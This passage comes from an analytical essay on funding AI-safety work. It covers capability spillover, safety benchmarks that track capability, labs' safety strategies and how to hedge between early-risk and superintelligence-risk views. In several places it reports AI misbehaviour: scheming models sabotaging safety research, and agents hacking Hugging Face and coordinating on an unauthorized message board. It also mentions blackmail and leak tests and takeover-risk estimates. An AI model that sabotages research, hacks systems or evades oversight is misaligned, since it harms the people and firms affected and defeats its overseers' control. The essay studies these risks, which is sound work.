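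Secrecy would also hold back software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, report faults and make small changes, though it might do little harm to a single theoretical insight. The commenter who made this point would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Under the break-even rule, the tools would have to add 0.6 points to the chance of survival to justify that speedup if v = 0.1, and 2.4 points if v = 0.4. That is a lot to expect from tools that developers might use mainly to improve performance.

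### Do safety benchmarks mostly measure capability?

A safety project that also greatly advances capabilities can still be worthwhile if it makes AI much safer, but people can mistake a capability gain for a safety gain. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often safety benchmarks could lead to this mistake. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched.

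A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about long texts, as used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
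| Recognizes everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treats demographic groups equally | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resists human-written attempts to bypass its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |

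Around half the benchmarks had a high positive correlation with capability. The choice of metric could matter as much as the choice of topic. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

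These results are mainly a reason to lower g. Suppose a company reports that a model trained with a new safety method scores ten points higher on truthfulness, and models that became equally capable without such a method usually gain nine. The method then deserves credit for about one point. The study did not measure d, since capable models could do well on a safety test even if work on the test didn't make models more capable. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

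Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, which is sensible for someone who worries about later systems. But their data cannot establish their other conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. Their alignment benchmarks measure whether people like a model's answers, while theorists such as Wentworth worry about wrong answers that people like. They also say that current alignment benchmarks would miss such answers if they persist in more capable models.

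Later studies have found weaker links to capability, mostly with different tests:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour. Its measure of capability was a ranking based on users' votes, which Ren and colleagues had examined as an alignment benchmark.
- Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models' general knowledge with their behaviour as agents. The correlation with success at customer-service tasks was 0.60. The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 in an expanded group of 40, though the difference could be chance.
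- *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing*. Benchmarks with little link to capability mostly had little correlation with one another either, apart from three tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

The finding about half of benchmarks therefore applies to the tests and models of 2024, and a funder should ask for each new test's correlation with capability. A low correlation does not show that a test measures safety, since a bad metric can give high scores to behaviour that is neither capable nor safe. On one benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

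### Research agents

People disagree most about spillover from AI research agents, which can work on either safety or capabilities. A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected to Shlegeris's hope of getting useful research out of scheming AI, arguing that companies would use the same techniques to speed up superintelligence research at least as much. If scheming would otherwise make AI too unreliable to use, solving that problem would also give companies a stronger incentive to build smarter systems.

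Shlegeris replied that this argument counts against anything that gives AI developers more options, though he accepted that it could still be right. He thought it was generally a good bet to let developers get more useful work for a given level of safety. The commenter answered that the argument is a problem for any plan without a pause.

According to Greenblatt, techniques for getting research out of scheming models speed up capabilities only if the schemers would otherwise have sabotaged capabilities research. Techniques for getting good research out of models that are not scheming, mostly by checking their work, could help capabilities more widely. Lifland suggested that schemers would be more likely to sabotage safety research than capabilities research, partly because capabilities research has clearer metrics, which make sabotage harder. If so, preventing sabotage helps safety more than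 capabilities. Another commenter doubted that schemers would prefer to sabotage safety research, because a new superintelligence might be as dangerous to them as to humans.

An agent that speeds up safety and capabilities research equally still leaves less time for work it doesn't speed up. Suppose superintelligence is 24 months away and an agent doubles the speed of all AI research. Researchers complete the same amount of safety work before superintelligence arrives, but it arrives in 12 months. Governments have half as long to negotiate, as do people trying to understand the results. Someone who relies mainly on technical research might accept this, but someone who relies on a treaty should not.

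The break-even rule can help in choosing between tools. Suppose a general research agent adds 0.5 points to the chance of survival and brings superintelligence two months nearer, while a narrower tool that looks for errors in alignment papers adds 0.3 points and brings it one week nearer. If v = 0.1, the general agent is slightly better, with a net gain of 0.3 points compared with 0.28 for the narrow tool. If v = 0.4, the general agent has a net loss of 0.3 points, while the narrow tool still gains about 0.2.

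### Would the gains come anyway?

Christiano's argument that companies would have adopted human feedback later anyway is a good reason to lower d, but not to ignore d. If a method makes AI progress 5% faster, and someone else would have found it six months later, publishing it now brings superintelligence about 0.3 months closer. If v = 0.4, that is a loss of 0.12 points.

The same argument also lowers g. If someone else would have discovered the method six months later, the project should get credit only for those six months. Habryka complained that people who worked on human feedback had said both that the method was inevitable and that their own work on it made a difference. Christiano answered that starting early lets researchers move on to the next problem sooner. That makes the two claims consistent, but the project's value then depends on how useful the next steps are.

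Another reply is that companies adopt safety methods that also improve their products. Suppose a method would add one point if every developer used it. It adds 0.1 points if 10% of developers adopt it because it makes models slower and more expensive, but 0.8 points if 80% adopt it because it makes models better. In the second case, with v = 0.4, the method is worthwhile as long as it brings superintelligence nearer by less than two months. Some people say such a method has a negative alignment tax, because the safer system is also more competitive.

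But adoption is valuable only if the method prevents a failure that matters. Companies widely adopted training on human feedback, but Wentworth attributes slop partly to training that rewards answers people like. Critics also worry that this training hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without human feedback, and that companies would otherwise have found cruder ways to hide the same problems. He agreed that work on human feedback is not automatically good for safety and should address a real alignment failure.

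### Choosing what to do and what to publish

Researchers can often reduce spillover without abandoning a project. They can build a tool for checking research before they build a general agent, or test a method on a small model instead of tuning it for record performance. When they compare safety methods, they should use the same underlying model for each and report capability scores next to the safety scores. Someone outside the team should estimate d, because people who like a project tend to underestimate its downsides.

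Publication is a separate decision, with its own benefits and costs. For example, suppose sharing a result privately with other safety researchers would add 0.3 points and cost 0.1 months, while publishing it would add 0.5 points and cost one month. Publishing adds 0.2 points for an extra 0.9 months, so it is better only if v is below about 0.22. These are the main choices:

- Publish in full if the benefit depends on wide use and the work does little to improve performance. Most tests for dangerous behaviour and demonstrations of failures should qualify.
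- Publish the finding but not the recipe if outsiders mainly need to know that a problem exists. A team could show that a training method produces reward-seeking without releasing the changes that made the training more efficient.
- Share with a limited group if a result could speed up frontier models but other safety researchers need it. The group should agree in advance on who can join, what members may do with the results and what happens if someone moves to a capabilities team.
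- Delay publication if there is a particular event to wait for, such as a fix for a weakness or the start of a rule on internal use. The team should set a date for reviewing the decision.
- Drop or redesign the project if it fails the break-even test even when kept private.

Secrecy works less well inside an AI company, because the company's own capabilities researchers may still see the result. Withholding a paper mostly slows competitors, though a safety team can ask for separate rules on who inside the company has access. Secrecy also gains less time if other companies' research agents can quickly find the same result. If a method speeds up progress by 5% and those agents would find it within a month, keeping it private saves at most about a day and a half.

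Avoiding spillover entirely would also have a downside. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that the researchers most likely to hold back are those who worry about alignment, which would leave more of the frontier to people who think capable AI will be aligned automatically. A funder should therefore be strictest about projects that offer large capability gains and only a vague safety benefit, and accept small or short-lived spillover from work that addresses a specific failure.

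## Reading safety organizations' strategies as bets

Funders usually give to organizations rather than single projects. Every organization works on some failures and neglects others, so a funder who supports it is also backing a view of when the danger is greatest. Few organizations state that view, so funders usually have to infer it.

### Four kinds of evidence

1. The stated plan. Ask which failure the plan would prevent, and at what stage of capability that failure happens. Arb Research does part of this by giving research agendas a "target case". For control it is the worst case, because the researchers assume that the AI is already working against them. For unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, it is a pessimistic case.
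2. Spending and staff. The shares that go to different kinds of work, and changes in them, usually say more than the total.
3. The AI systems it studies. A group that worries about superintelligence but experiments on near-human models is betting that its findings will carry over. A group that worries about near-human models doesn't need that bet.
4. The result that would make it change course. Organizations rarely publish one, so look at what came before their past changes.

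When the evidence conflicts, actions that require a sacrifice deserve more weight than documents. An organization can publish an essay in a week, but closing a team means losing people it may have spent years recruiting.

### Companies that build frontier AI

Anthropic set out its position in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, which describes three scenarios. In the easy one, existing training methods are nearly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a lot of good research can prevent it. In the hard one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so it shouldn't be built. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence of this and raise the alarm.

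On paper this is a hedge, but Anthropic doesn't say how it would recognize the hard scenario, and it warns in the essay that a hard scenario might look like an easy one until very powerful AI exists. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including Interpretability, Control and Alignment Stress-Testing, and none has a name that suggests theoretical work. This staffing and Anthropic's experiments on research agents suggest a narrower bet on the intermediate scenario, in which people align early systems well enough to get their help with later ones.

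Anthropic's strategy may be shifting. Dario Amodei has recently published a second essay calling for the frontier to be paced. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the essay describes what AI legislation should include and some steps Anthropic has taken on its own. This approach is closer to what the 2023 essay recommends for the hard scenario, though Anthropic released a more capable model only weeks before the second essay.

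Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, mainly concerns AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at non-physical tasks, which is close to early transformative AI. Under this plan, better training and supervision should produce an aligned model, and monitoring and limits on access should prevent severe harm if the model is misaligned anyway. The plan assumes that capabilities will not jump far ahead without a matching increase in computing power and research effort. If that assumption holds, researchers can test their methods on each generation of AI before a much more capable one arrives. A large jump without a matching increase would therefore be a good reason for the company to change its plan.

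OpenAI's strategy is harder to read because it has changed. With its Superalignment team in 2023, OpenAI explicitly bet that superintelligence was the main danger and that early AI would be the means of dealing with it. The team was meant to solve the problem in four years but lasted less than one. When Leike resigned, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight other people who had left by August of that year, including the cofounder John Schulman. In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI.

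In 2025 Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. Much of the company's public safety work appeared in the reports that accompany new models. This suggests that OpenAI shifted towards the safety of existing products, although its leaders' recent calls for limits on superintelligence show that some of them still expect serious danger later. Part of the original plan moved to Anthropic with Leike. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the eight people Fortune named, also went there and helped run the experiment on ten alignment failures.

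Ilya Sutskever and two others founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They promised that safe superintelligence would be the company's only product, and that this would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The plan gives up most of what a developer can learn by releasing weaker systems first, so it makes most sense for someone who thinks commercial pressure is a bigger problem than lack of experience with those systems. The company has published little about its methods, so outsiders can judge it almost only by its stated plan. That plan may have changed, since Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually.

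Arb Research estimated in 2025 that safety teams made up less than 5% of Anthropic's staff, less than 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, less than 2% at Meta and less than 1% at xAI. These figures are rough, since the reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. Even so, every company's largest bet is on building more capable AI, and its safety strategy covers only how it divides the small share of effort left for safety.

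### Groups that test and control models

Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research are making different bets, although all three study near-human models and are interested in AI that works against its developers.

Redwood Research's best-known work, on AI control, fits the view that risk peaks early. Redwood describes its subject as AI that purposefully acts against its developers' interests, and it advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic on this. But its work now extends beyond control. One of its recent posts argues for speeding up AI's conceptual reasoning, the ability to do work similar to philosophy, because alignment research needs it. This would help prepare for handing that research off to AI. Redwood now seems to be betting both that early AI is dangerous in itself and that later safety depends on how well early AI does research.

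METR focuses on what happens inside AI companies. It measures how much AI speeds up AI research and whether companies can monitor their own agents. In August 2026, two of its staff and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. METR's choice of work suggests that it expects serious danger once AI can automate research, possibly before the public sees the models involved. It would have much less reason to do this work if there were clear evidence that automation had stalled.

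Apollo is looking further ahead, since it now prioritizes research on the causes of scheming over tests of current models. It would have to rethink this priority if scheming turned out to have largely different causes in larger models than in smaller ones.

UK AISI is making at least two bets. It tests frontier models, which is mainly useful if near-human systems are dangerous or if we can learn about their successors from them. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, offers grants of up to £1 million and invites work from fields such as complexity theory and game theory, where researchers can look for guarantees that would still hold when an AI is much more capable than its overseers.

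The theoretical bet has since received more money elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, now leads Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for it, more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million.

### MIRI's changes of course

MIRI has changed its strategy several times and has usually explained why, so its history is a good test of the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral, but then concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and careful reasoning, and in 2013 it made agent foundations its main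 work.

In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to a programme that involved more engineering and was mostly kept private. Its researchers were looking for a way to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used to train today's models. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but said it was disappointed with the concrete results.

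MIRI gave up on the project a year later. In its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the reason for stopping, because Soares thought the field was working to a deadline and that even a promising project was not worth continuing if it moved too slowly. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme and others began new experiments.

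This admission concerned the 2017 programme. Agent foundations, which people sometimes assume ended then, continued at MIRI for more than three years. MIRI's leaders said they remained quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals, and they did not conclude that other people's methods were better.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and found none it wanted to back heavily. GPT-4 and its predecessor then impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, which made them more doubtful that technical work would be ready in time. The public and policymakers also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. These two developments changed its view of politics, and in January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human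 AI. One senior colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was best at research and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more.

Hiring followed the announcement. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reported that MIRI was expanding its communications team and starting a team for technical AI governance. At the end of June the agent foundations team left. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. Team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process had taken up much of his research time that year and that he had not yet found funding.

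A commenter asked why MIRI would stop supporting the research that the pause it wanted was meant to make time for. A MIRI staff member answered that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI still sponsors a little alignment work.

This history shows why a change of strategy is weak evidence of a change in beliefs about risk. MIRI has thought for more than 20 years that the main danger comes from AI much smarter than people, but it changed its estimate of which work would help before the deadline. In the formula for dividing effort, k changed and r stayed roughly the same.

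This change in strategy barely shows in MIRI's total budget. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, compared with $7.7 million in 2020, when most of its work was technical research. By late 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and its governance team had just published the draft agreement to halt superintelligence. Its best-known recent product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares from September 2025. In a retrospective with the same title a year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) noted that a member of Congress had held up the book in the chamber.

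Donors have since given MIRI enough money to grow. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, short of its $6 million target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million. Together, these donations would cover about two years of MIRI's planned spending of $8 million a year.

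MIRI is using some of the money to reach people who have never thought about superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) presents AI StopWatch, a news service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy. MIRI hopes that its readers will become interested in the long-term risks. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with advertisements planned for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In a forum post, *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill anyone. Another commenter thought that enough people already knew the idea for the advertisement to work.

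MIRI's Technical Governance Team mostly studies how to verify and enforce a halt, including whether someone could train a model covertly across many sites during a pause. It has also published findings that count against its own plan. In December 2025 it suggested that, for developers who are catching up, the computing power needed to reach a given ability might fall by a factor of about 60 each year, not the factor of three cited in the draft agreement. If that is right, limits on hardware would fail much sooner. MIRI has not published a result that would make it abandon its campaign for a halt, but its record suggests it would abandon it if it lost hope of succeeding in time.

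### A funder that backs both views

Coefficient Giving says that one of its teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others work by subject and hedge across possible arrival dates. From this we can infer what Coefficient thinks about timing, but not when it thinks risk peaks, because someone can expect AI to automate research next year and still think that nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence.

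Coefficient's grants give a better idea of how it views the stages. Besides the money for Resolution, its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient seems to be supporting control, theory and better information at once. But the four sums total about $308 million, less than a third of what it expects to commit in 2026, so the grants it chose to describe may not be typical.

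### The organizations compared

| Organization | Assumed peak of risk | Main safety work | Evidence for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open on paper; in practice, early AI and its first successors | Experiments on its own models; automated alignment research | Its 2023 essay; the subjects of its 13 safety teams |
| Google DeepMind | Around the level of top human experts | Supervision, monitoring, interpretability | The scope of its 2025 plan, and its assumption of no large jumps |
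| OpenAI | Superintelligence until 2024, unclear since | Tests and safeguards for its own models | The end of Superalignment without a named successor |
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Safety research alongside capabilities research | Its founding promise and little else |
| Redwood Research | Early transformative AI, then the handoff | Control; better research from AI | Worst-case assumptions; recent posts on conceptual reasoning |
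| METR | Early, while AI automates research inside companies | Measurement; investigations of companies | Its choice of what to measure |
| Apollo Research | Later than today's models | Research on how scheming develops | Tests of current models come second |
| UK AISI | Both stages | Tests of frontier models; grants for alignment research | Two programmes with different assumptions |
| MIRI | Superintelligence | Public campaigns; design of a halt | Its stated aims, and more than 20 years of concern with the same danger |
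| Coefficient Giving | Both stages | Grants for control, theory and information | Its largest described grants |

The readings of MIRI and Google DeepMind are the most reliable, because both have published detailed reasons for their strategies. The reading of Safe Superintelligence is close to a guess, and the reading of METR relies on the assumption that METR measures the risks it worries about.

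### Where the inference fails

Even an organization's exact budget would not show where it thinks the risk lies, because the best split also depends on the returns to each kind of work. A group that spends 80% of its money on early systems might think the early risk is four times as high as the later one, or it might think the two risks are equal and the returns to early work are four times as high.

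A group may also fill a gap that others have left. Suppose the field spends $100 million on early systems and $10 million on superintelligence, and returns are equally strong. Someone who puts the early risk at 50% and the later risk at 10% should still give the next dollar to superintelligence, where it does about twice as much good, until spending there reaches roughly $20 million. An outsider who saw this person give $5 million to superintelligence theory would probably assume, wrongly, that they thought the later risk was higher. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites people to fill gaps by asking founders to take on critical problems "that no one owns".

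An organization's strategy also depends on its staff's skills. An institute staffed by mathematicians will do mathematics whatever its founder thinks about when a catastrophe might happen. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, so its portfolio partly reflects which proposals its grantmakers have the expertise and time to assess.

The need for access pushes groups towards working on existing models. METR, Apollo and Redwood can do some of their most valuable work only if a company lets them in, and the company decides what they see. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) points out that OpenAI itself brought in Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face attack. An invitation like this is a good reason to spend a month on one company's agents, whatever the investigators think about superintelligence.

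A change in funding can change an organization's strategy even when its beliefs stay the same. Stan reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI. If a group got 80% of its income from donors whose wealth was all in AI companies, and those donors cut their giving in proportion to their losses, the group would lose 64% of its budget. It might close its theory programme because of the crash, and outsiders could easily conclude that it had lost faith in theory.

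AI companies also have a commercial interest in research on near-human models because it can improve their products. Some critics think these interests affect nonprofits too. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism, a movement that supplies many of the field's donors and staff, has grown too close to AI companies. If he is right, groups funded through that movement may avoid campaigning for a halt even when their beliefs support one. But MIRI's $10 million from Moskovitz shows that a donor with ties to the movement will sometimes fund such a campaign.

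A funder can avoid some of these problems by asking an organization's leaders for separate estimates of the risk and the returns at each stage. The funder can also ask what they would do with twice the money, no conditions and full access to every company's models. If they would do much the same work, their current strategy is probably a good guide to their beliefs. If they would move half their staff to something else, their current work reflects their circumstances, which a grant may be able to change.

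## Hedging between the two views

A funder who has asked everyone for estimates may still be unable to rule out either view. The simplest way to allow for both is to average the splits the two views imply, weighting each by how probable the funder thinks that view is.

Suppose a funder has 60% credence in an early-risk view that would give empirical work 80% of the effort, and 40% credence in a late-risk view that would give it 20%. The share for empirical work is then

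0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%

The other 44% goes to theory and to slowing development.

### Why averaging works

The average is the best choice if returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal, meaning that effort would achieve as much if one view is true as if the other is. Let x be the share for empirical work and a the share that a view recommends. On that view, the value of the split is

V = a ln x + (1 − a) ln(1 − x)

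Moving a little effort into empirical work gains a/x and loses (1 − a)/(1 − x) per unit moved. These are equal when x = a, so the formula does favour the share that the view recommends. A funder who is unsure should maximize the credence-weighted sum of the two views' formulas. Collecting the terms gives

0.56 ln x + 0.44 ln(1 − x)

This has the same shape as before, with 0.56 in place of a, so the best share is 56%.

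Multiplying the whole budget by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to V, so we can express the loss from a poor split as an equivalent budget cut. If 56% is best, choosing 44% is as bad as losing about 3% of the budget. Adopting the 80% that the favoured view recommends is as bad as losing about 14%. It is therefore well worth making a rough estimate of credences, but probably not worth spending months refining it.

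### Unequal stakes

The stakes are rarely equal. Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, says the relative value of work aimed at different scenarios equals the ratio of the scenarios' probabilities times the ratio of the work's leverage. Leverage is how much difference the work would make if its scenario came about. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the same two factors to compare early and late arrival dates for AI.

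To apply this to the two views, multiply each credence p by the stakes w before averaging:

share = (p₁w₁a₁ + p₂w₂a₂) / (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂)

If effort would achieve three times as much in a world where the late-risk view is true, the share for empirical work falls from 56% to 40%. If it would achieve three times as much in a world where the early-risk view is true, the share rises to 69%.

The stakes in this sense can be low even when the danger is great. Suppose that on the early-risk view, humanity has a 70% chance of getting through the early stage and a 90% chance of then surviving superintelligence. On an extremely pessimistic late-risk view, those chances are 90% and 1%. In the two-stage model, with equally strong returns everywhere, a 10% increase in all safety effort would add about 2.4 percentage points to the chance of survival on the early-risk view, but only about 0.1 points on the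 pessimistic one. Weighting by these stakes raises the share for empirical work to 78%, even though the funder still has 40% credence in the pessimistic view. With a milder late-risk view, where the chances are 95% and 30%, the share is 58%.

So extreme pessimists have little influence on a funder who averages in this way, unless they can point to something that would work. Many of them think an international halt would work. If they are right, the stakes on their view are high again, but this justifies giving more to efforts to bring about a halt, not to every kind of work they prefer.

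### Projects that are too large or that conflict

The formula assumes a funder can divide effort as finely as they like. Suppose someone with $10 million wants to put $4.4 million into theory, but the smallest theory group that could succeed costs $5 million. Rounding up is equivalent to losing only 0.7% of the budget, so they should do it. If the smallest useful group costs $9 million, funding it would be equivalent to losing about 48%, so they should look for partners or leave the project to a richer funder.

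The formula also assumes that money spent for one view does no harm on the other, which can be false when safety research speeds up AI. Under the break-even rule for such side effects, the general research agent in the earlier example gained 0.3 points when a month of lead time was worth 0.1 points, and lost 0.3 when a month was worth 0.4. The narrower tool for finding errors in alignment papers gained about 0.28 and 0.2 in the same two cases. Suppose the lower value of lead time goes with the early-risk view and the higher value with the late one. For a funder with 60% credence in the early-risk view, the agent is then worth 0.06 points on average and the narrow tool about 0.25. The narrow tool is therefore a much better choice, even though the agent does slightly better on the view that the funder thinks more likely.

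Averaging can also lead a funder to support projects that conflict. For example, it could pay one group to speed up automated research and another to campaign for a ban on it, and each would undo some of the other's work. The funder would do better to choose one group, or to fund something neither opposes.

### Choosing the split with the least regret

People who distrust their credences too much to use them can instead look at how much each split would lose if each view were true, and choose the split whose worst loss is smallest. The table gives these losses as a percentage of the budget.

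| Share for empirical work | Loss if the early-risk view is true | Loss if the late-risk view is true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 56% |
| 56% | 12% | 24% |
| 50% | 18% | 18% |
| 20% | 56% | 0% |

An even split minimizes the worst-case loss. Here it is close to the credence-weighted split, and choosing between them makes little difference. But if the funder had 95% credence in the early-risk view, an even split would still minimize the worst-case loss, while credence weighting would give empirical work a 77% share.

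Minimizing regret is also sensitive to views that hardly anyone believes. Suppose someone adds a third view, on which empirical work deserves only 1% of the effort. The split that minimizes the worst loss then gives empirical work 36%, however improbable the new view is. If the funder has 1% credence in the new view, the credence-weighted share falls only from 56% to 55%.

For these reasons, credences are the better basis for the split, and regret is more useful as a check. A funder may find that the chosen split would waste half the budget if a view held by many informed people is correct. That funder should look again at why their credence in the view is so low.

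### Dividing resources among worldviews

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, faced a broader version of this problem in choosing between causes such as global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained its policy of putting significant resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, values or methods that favours a certain kind of giving.

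He guessed that in causes like AI risk, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a unit of money does five times as much good under the best one as under any of the others. Ten units spent on the best one do 2 × 5 = 10 units of good. One unit spent on each does 5 + 9 = 14. The best worldview would have to be more than nine times as good as the others for concentrating on it to do more good.

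Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but Karnofsky points out that a philanthropist whose grants achieve nothing suffers no equivalent of bankruptcy. His argument therefore does not depend on a fear of backing the wrong view. The same reasoning applies to AI risk if funders care only about the overall chance of survival. Such funders should hedge because returns diminish or because they expect to learn more, rather than for the comfort of having been partly right.

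Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, puts more weight on moral disagreement. The argument it presents as most compelling is that people who disagree about values may have no common scale for comparing, say, animal suffering with human welfare. This argument applies only weakly to the two views of AI risk, because people on both sides mostly want to prevent the same catastrophe and disagree about facts. A funder can therefore compare their proposals by how much each would raise the chance of survival, and doesn't owe either view a share of funding out of fairness.

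Karnofsky's practical reasons apply better here. An organization that already employs someone who understands theory can expand its theory programme quickly if its views change. He thought having one full-time person on each cause, supported by one to three others who know enough to give informed feedback, brought a huge benefit, and that returns fell rapidly after that. By this standard, even a funder with two grantmakers could keep one on each side of the disagreement.

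### Plans for different amounts of political will

A funder also has to hedge over how hard companies and governments will try to reduce misalignment risk. In his 2025 plans for addressing that risk, Greenblatt matches the work to the available political will and the lead time it provides.

| Plan | Who is trying | Lead time | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | Extensive safety work during a slow, controlled rise in capability |
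| B | The US government | One to three years | Concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | A quick and perhaps makeshift handoff to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Getting safety research out of AI with limited computing power; preparing a handoff that might be safe |

There is also a Plan E, for a world in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In that case, the priority is to create some political will.

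These plans apply whichever stage someone thinks is more dangerous. Someone worried about superintelligence would prefer the world of Plan A, where theorists have time for work that must be done in sequence. But if they expect the world of Plan D, they should also want methods that about ten people could apply with few resources and little help from their employer.

Greenblatt's estimates led him to advise people to work mainly on Plans C and D. He put the risk of AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of ending up with Plan A and a 40% chance of ending up with Plan D. A project that removed a tenth of the risk under Plan A would then reduce the overall risk by 0.07 percentage points, while one that removed a tenth of the risk under Plan D would reduce it by 1.8 points.

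This calculation takes political will as given, though people can try to change it. On the same figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A reduces the overall risk by 0.38 percentage points, so a campaign that moved five points would do about as much good as the technical project under Plan D. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A to about 19%, because the lower figure required nearly ideal execution. Moving one point would then reduce the overall risk by 0.26 points. On this estimate, campaigns are still competitive with technical work, but a good deal of risk would remain even if they succeeded.

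Following one plan can also lead to another. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a company following Plan C should use some of its AI labour to buy time, for example by improving the technology for verifying agreements or by demonstrating the risks to governments. If this works, the world moves towards Plan B or A. A funder can prepare by paying for early versions of the same tools.

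### Plans that survive a false assumption

Michael Dickens, who doubts that companies would spend enough on automated alignment research, complains more generally that most safety plans are depth-first, meaning that they describe a single path on which every step has to work. He listed eight conditions that Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan depends on, and said there were many more. If each of the eight had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all eight held would be 43%.

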